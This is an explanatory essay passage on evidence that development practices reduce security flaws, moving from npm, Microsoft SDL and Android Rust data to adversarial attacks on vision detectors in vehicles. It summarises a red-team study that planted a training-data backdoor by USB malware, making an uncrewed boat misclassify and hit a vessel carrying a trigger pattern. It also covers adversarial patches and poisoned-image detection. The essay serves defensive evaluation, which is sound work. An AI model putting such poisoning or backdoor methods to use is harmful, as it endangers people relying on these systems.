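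Part of the association may also be circular. Zahan and Williams describe the overall score as a weighted average of all 18 checks, one of which counts open vulnerabilities. If that check stayed in the score, having ten or more open vulnerabilities would lower a project's score by at least 0.7 points, which is a lot when 90 per cent of the projects score 3.6 or less. Their analysis of individual practices avoids this problem. Of the five practices that best predicted the number of open vulnerabilities, four were associated with fewer vulnerabilities after matching, while code review was associated with more.

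Matching can't be the whole reason for the reversal, because open vulnerabilities already fell as scores rose before the researchers adjusted for anything. The change in what the researchers counted probably matters more. A project whose developers find, report and fix ten flaws has ten vulnerabilities by the 2022 method and none by the 2025 method, while one whose developers never look for flaws may have none by either. The result for code review fits this explanation, since reviewers find flaws that would otherwise go unreported.

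The same problem would affect any count of reported weaknesses in object detectors, because a company that attacks its own detector every week will know of more adversarial patches that fool it than a company that never tests.

The 2025 study still uses data from a single point in time, so it can't show whether the practices came before the improvement. Projects with good practices may also have more money or more skilled developers, and the researchers measured neither.

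### Before and after at Microsoft and Google

A company that changes its development process can compare products made before and after the change. Microsoft began intensive security reviews of its software in 2002 and developed them into a standard process, the Security Development Lifecycle. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes the steps. Teams identify possible threats during design (threat modelling), check their code with automated tools and by hand, and feed the program malformed inputs to see whether it fails. A separate security team reviews the product before release. Microsoft's security staff considered threat modelling the most important step.

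Windows Server 2003 was the first Microsoft operating system built with large parts of this process. According to Microsoft, it had 63 per cent fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in its first year than Windows 2000. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* gives a similar comparison, with 62 security bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003. Microsoft later said that Windows Vista was on track to have about half as many vulnerabilities as Windows XP SP2, despite containing more code.

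These are large differences, but Microsoft was counting flaws in its own products. It also had to rate the older flaws retrospectively, because it had no formal severity scale when it released Windows 2000. Its total number of security bulletins fell from 72 in 2002 to 45 in 2004. The new process could have caused some of that decline, but so could other changes at the company in those years. Lipner and Howard called it "premature" to make conclusive claims, given the small samples.

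Tests by an outsider who runs the same test on old and new versions are better evidence, because the testing effort is equal. Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* cites tests by the security researcher Dan Kaminsky, who used malformed inputs and found significantly fewer vulnerabilities after Microsoft adopted the SDL.

Google has written a growing share of new Android code in Rust instead of C or C++. In C and C++, a programmer's mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it should not touch, and attackers often exploit such errors. Rust, a newer language, blocks most of these errors automatically. The Hacker News (2025) reports that memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 by 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that they made up less than 20 per cent of all Android vulnerabilities in 2025, compared with over 70 per cent in 2019.

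The memory-safety share of vulnerabilities could fall simply because other flaws became more common, so the rate per line of code is more convincing evidence. Vander Stoep reports one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical rate for Android's C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. A rate based on a single case is imprecise, but even six cases would give only 1.2 per million. People have also had more time to find flaws in the older code, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

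Total counts would be much less informative, because they can rise sharply without a matching decline in developers' care. For example, Google patched 25 Android vulnerabilities in October 2026 and over 200 in November (Arghire, 2026, *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities* and *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*).

### How far this carries over to detectors

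A software vulnerability is usually in a specific place in the code. For example, if a program copies a 300-character name into a space meant for 256, the extra characters overwrite other data. A programmer can prevent this for every name that is too long by adding one length check.

A trained detector has no such line of code to correct. Its sensitivity to adversarial inputs is spread across the same millions of weights it uses to recognise ordinary pedestrians. Developers can retrain it on a poster that fooled it, but another poster may still work. Counting a detector's adversarial vulnerabilities also makes little sense, since an attacker can generate as many altered images as they like, so the npm studies' main measure has no direct equivalent for a detector. A fair comparison needs success rates for attacks carried out with equal effort.

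The evidence from software studies applies to the ordinary code around the model. A detector runs on an operating system and uses many downloaded packages, and an attacker who gets in through one of them could replace the model or edit the camera images. Keeping those packages up to date protects a car's computer as it does any other.

A backdoor in a model is as hard to locate as any other learned behaviour, but it comes from particular training images or a particular downloaded file. A company with good records of both therefore has a better chance of removing the source and retraining.

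Android's experience suggests that development practices help most when they lead to a technical change that prevents a whole class of errors. Adversarial training is the nearest equivalent for detectors, but it only reduces their sensitivity to adversarial inputs. Teams also have much less incentive to adopt it. At Google, developers rolled back medium and large changes about a quarter as often in Rust as in C++, and Rust changes spent about 25 per cent less time in review. Adversarial training usually lengthens training runs and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Guidance that only suggests the method may therefore have little effect on a team whose managers judge it by accuracy.

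System design can also reduce the risk from a flaw. Android's Rust code had one potential vulnerability, but a separate component that manages the program's memory made it impossible to exploit and turned a silent error into a visible crash. Similarly, a radar that can brake on its own can protect against a camera's errors.

### Safety cases and red-team exercises

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that they built and tested in a driving simulator. A radar finds objects in the car's path, and a YOLO detector identifies which ones are pedestrians. The team followed a process from the University of York that requires 34 pieces of evidence, from data requirements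 to test logs.

Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. The system might miss a pedestrian, as in a hiding attack, or brake for something else, as in an appearing attack. They rated missing a pedestrian as more severe but false braking as harder for a driver to counteract, because a driver can brake when the system doesn't but can't easily prevent sudden braking.

They turned these hazards into numerical targets for objects that the car would hit within four seconds. One requires the detector to miss no more than 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres. Another requires that in 99 per cent of five-image sequences, taken at ten images a second, the detector misses a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image.

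The target for sequences would be useful in an adversarial test because it limits long gaps in detection. The printed P3A patch hid a person for 2.3 seconds, which would be 23 images at SMIRK's frame rate. But Borg and colleagues deliberately left attacks out and gave security a low priority, because ISO 21448, the safety standard they followed, excludes attacks. A safety case can therefore be complete under the standard it follows without any evidence about adversarial inputs.

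One of SMIRK's safety features might help an attacker. To avoid braking for the wrong objects, the system rejects detections that don't resemble its training data. A pedestrian in a garish patterned shirt may not resemble that data, so the system could reject a correct detection. A team that assessed safety and security together would have reason to test for this.

Walter, Barrett and Tam (2023), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, developed RED-AI, a checklist for finding such weaknesses through red-team exercises. They tried it on an uncrewed boat that the University of Plymouth operates with the Royal Navy. A person normally steers the boat by satellite link, but a YOLOv8 detector takes over if the link fails. The boat then continues if the detector finds nothing, and stops to wait if it detects an object. An attack that hid an object from the detector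 at that moment would leave the boat moving towards it.

In the early stages of the checklist, before any attack, Walter and colleagues found that the system had no defences against adversarial inputs, no checks on incoming images and little backup from other sensors. Several of the software packages used to develop such models had known vulnerabilities, most of which the developers could fix by updating the packages.

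They then planted a backdoor by using malware on a USB stick to alter the training data. The antivirus program in Windows 11 didn't detect the malware. The boat behaved normally until a printed multicoloured pattern came into view on another vessel. It then misclassified that vessel and, according to the paper, crashed into it. The researchers used a smaller boat with the same software for the more dangerous trials. Bright patterns worked from further away than camouflage patterns, and the position of the sun affected the result.

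The evidence on adversarial patches was weaker. Walter and colleagues digitally added a patch to an image, and the detector missed a vessel it had found with a confidence of 0.57 without the patch. They considered a physical patch one of the most likely attacks on the boat, but this test didn't show that a printed patch would work at sea.

They also trained a separate network to find poisoned images in a dataset. It found 71 per cent of them, and 88 per cent of the images it flagged were poisoned. If 90 of 10,000 images were poisoned, a tool with those rates would flag about 73 images, 64 of them correctly, and miss 26. Removing those 64 might weaken a backdoor, but the remaining 26 may be enough for some backdoors to work.

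The framework ends with repairs and a second round of attacks, but the published account includes neither. RED-AI therefore measured how many weaknesses a team could find in a system with no adversarial defences. To show that the process reduced vulnerability, the researchers would also have had to attack the repaired boat with patterns designed for its new defences.

In 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme of more systematic tests called GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception). Some groups developed defences and others evaluated them, using a shared platform called Armory to run the same attacks on different models. The programme also produced APRICOT, a collection of over 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places. GARD measured how well defences worked but did not assign companies to different development practices. A study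 that did assign them would also benefit from having separate groups develop and evaluate the systems.

### A trial that could answer the question

Suppose 32 teams each build a pedestrian detector and automatic braking for the same small delivery van. All get the same 10,000 photographs, the same computers and the same number of working hours. The organisers pair teams of similar experience and toss a coin to decide which team in each pair must follow a chosen guidance document, with an adviser to answer questions. The other team works as it normally would. Time spent on the guidance counts towards the working hours, since otherwise any benefit might come from the extra time.

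The organisers can't stop the second group from reading public guidance, so they should record what every team does but still compare the groups as they were assigned by coin toss. Moving careful teams from one group to the other afterwards would bring back the problem that the npm researchers had to adjust for.

Outside specialists then attack all 32 systems. They use a fixed list of attack types, with the same access, computing time and working hours for each system, but tailor each pattern to the detector and its defences. The organisers should not tell the specialists which group each team belonged to, and should keep some attack types secret from the teams until they have finished. The list should include simple tricks as well as optimised patches.

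The main result would be the share of test-track runs in which an attack prevents the van from braking in time for a dummy. The organisers would also measure needless braking and performance without an attack, because a van that braked constantly would resist attacks that hide objects but be useless. To test whether record-keeping helps, they could plant the same 90 poisoned images in every team's photographs and later check which detectors respond to the trigger.

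The number of teams limits what the trial can detect. For an 80 per cent chance of finding a real difference, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the approximate requirement is

teams per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*s*/*d*)²

Here *s* is the standard deviation of success rates between teams in the same group, and *d* is the difference between the groups' averages. If both are 15 percentage points, each group needs 16 teams. If *s* stays at 15 but guidance lowers success rates by only 5 points, each group needs about 140. Extra test runs on the same vans would make each team's score more precise but couldn't make up for having too few teams.

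Car manufacturers are unlikely to build dozens of competing systems for an experiment, so the teams would probably be students or small contractors, whose results might not apply to a large company. A manufacturer with many product teams could instead introduce the guidance to them in random order over two or three years, and have the same outsiders attack each team's detector before and after. Comparing these teams with those still waiting for the guidance would separate its effect from general improvements in detectors. If the manufacturer kept its older models, the outsiders could also attack every version at the end with the latest methods, so that newer detectors wouldn't look weaker just because attacks had improved.
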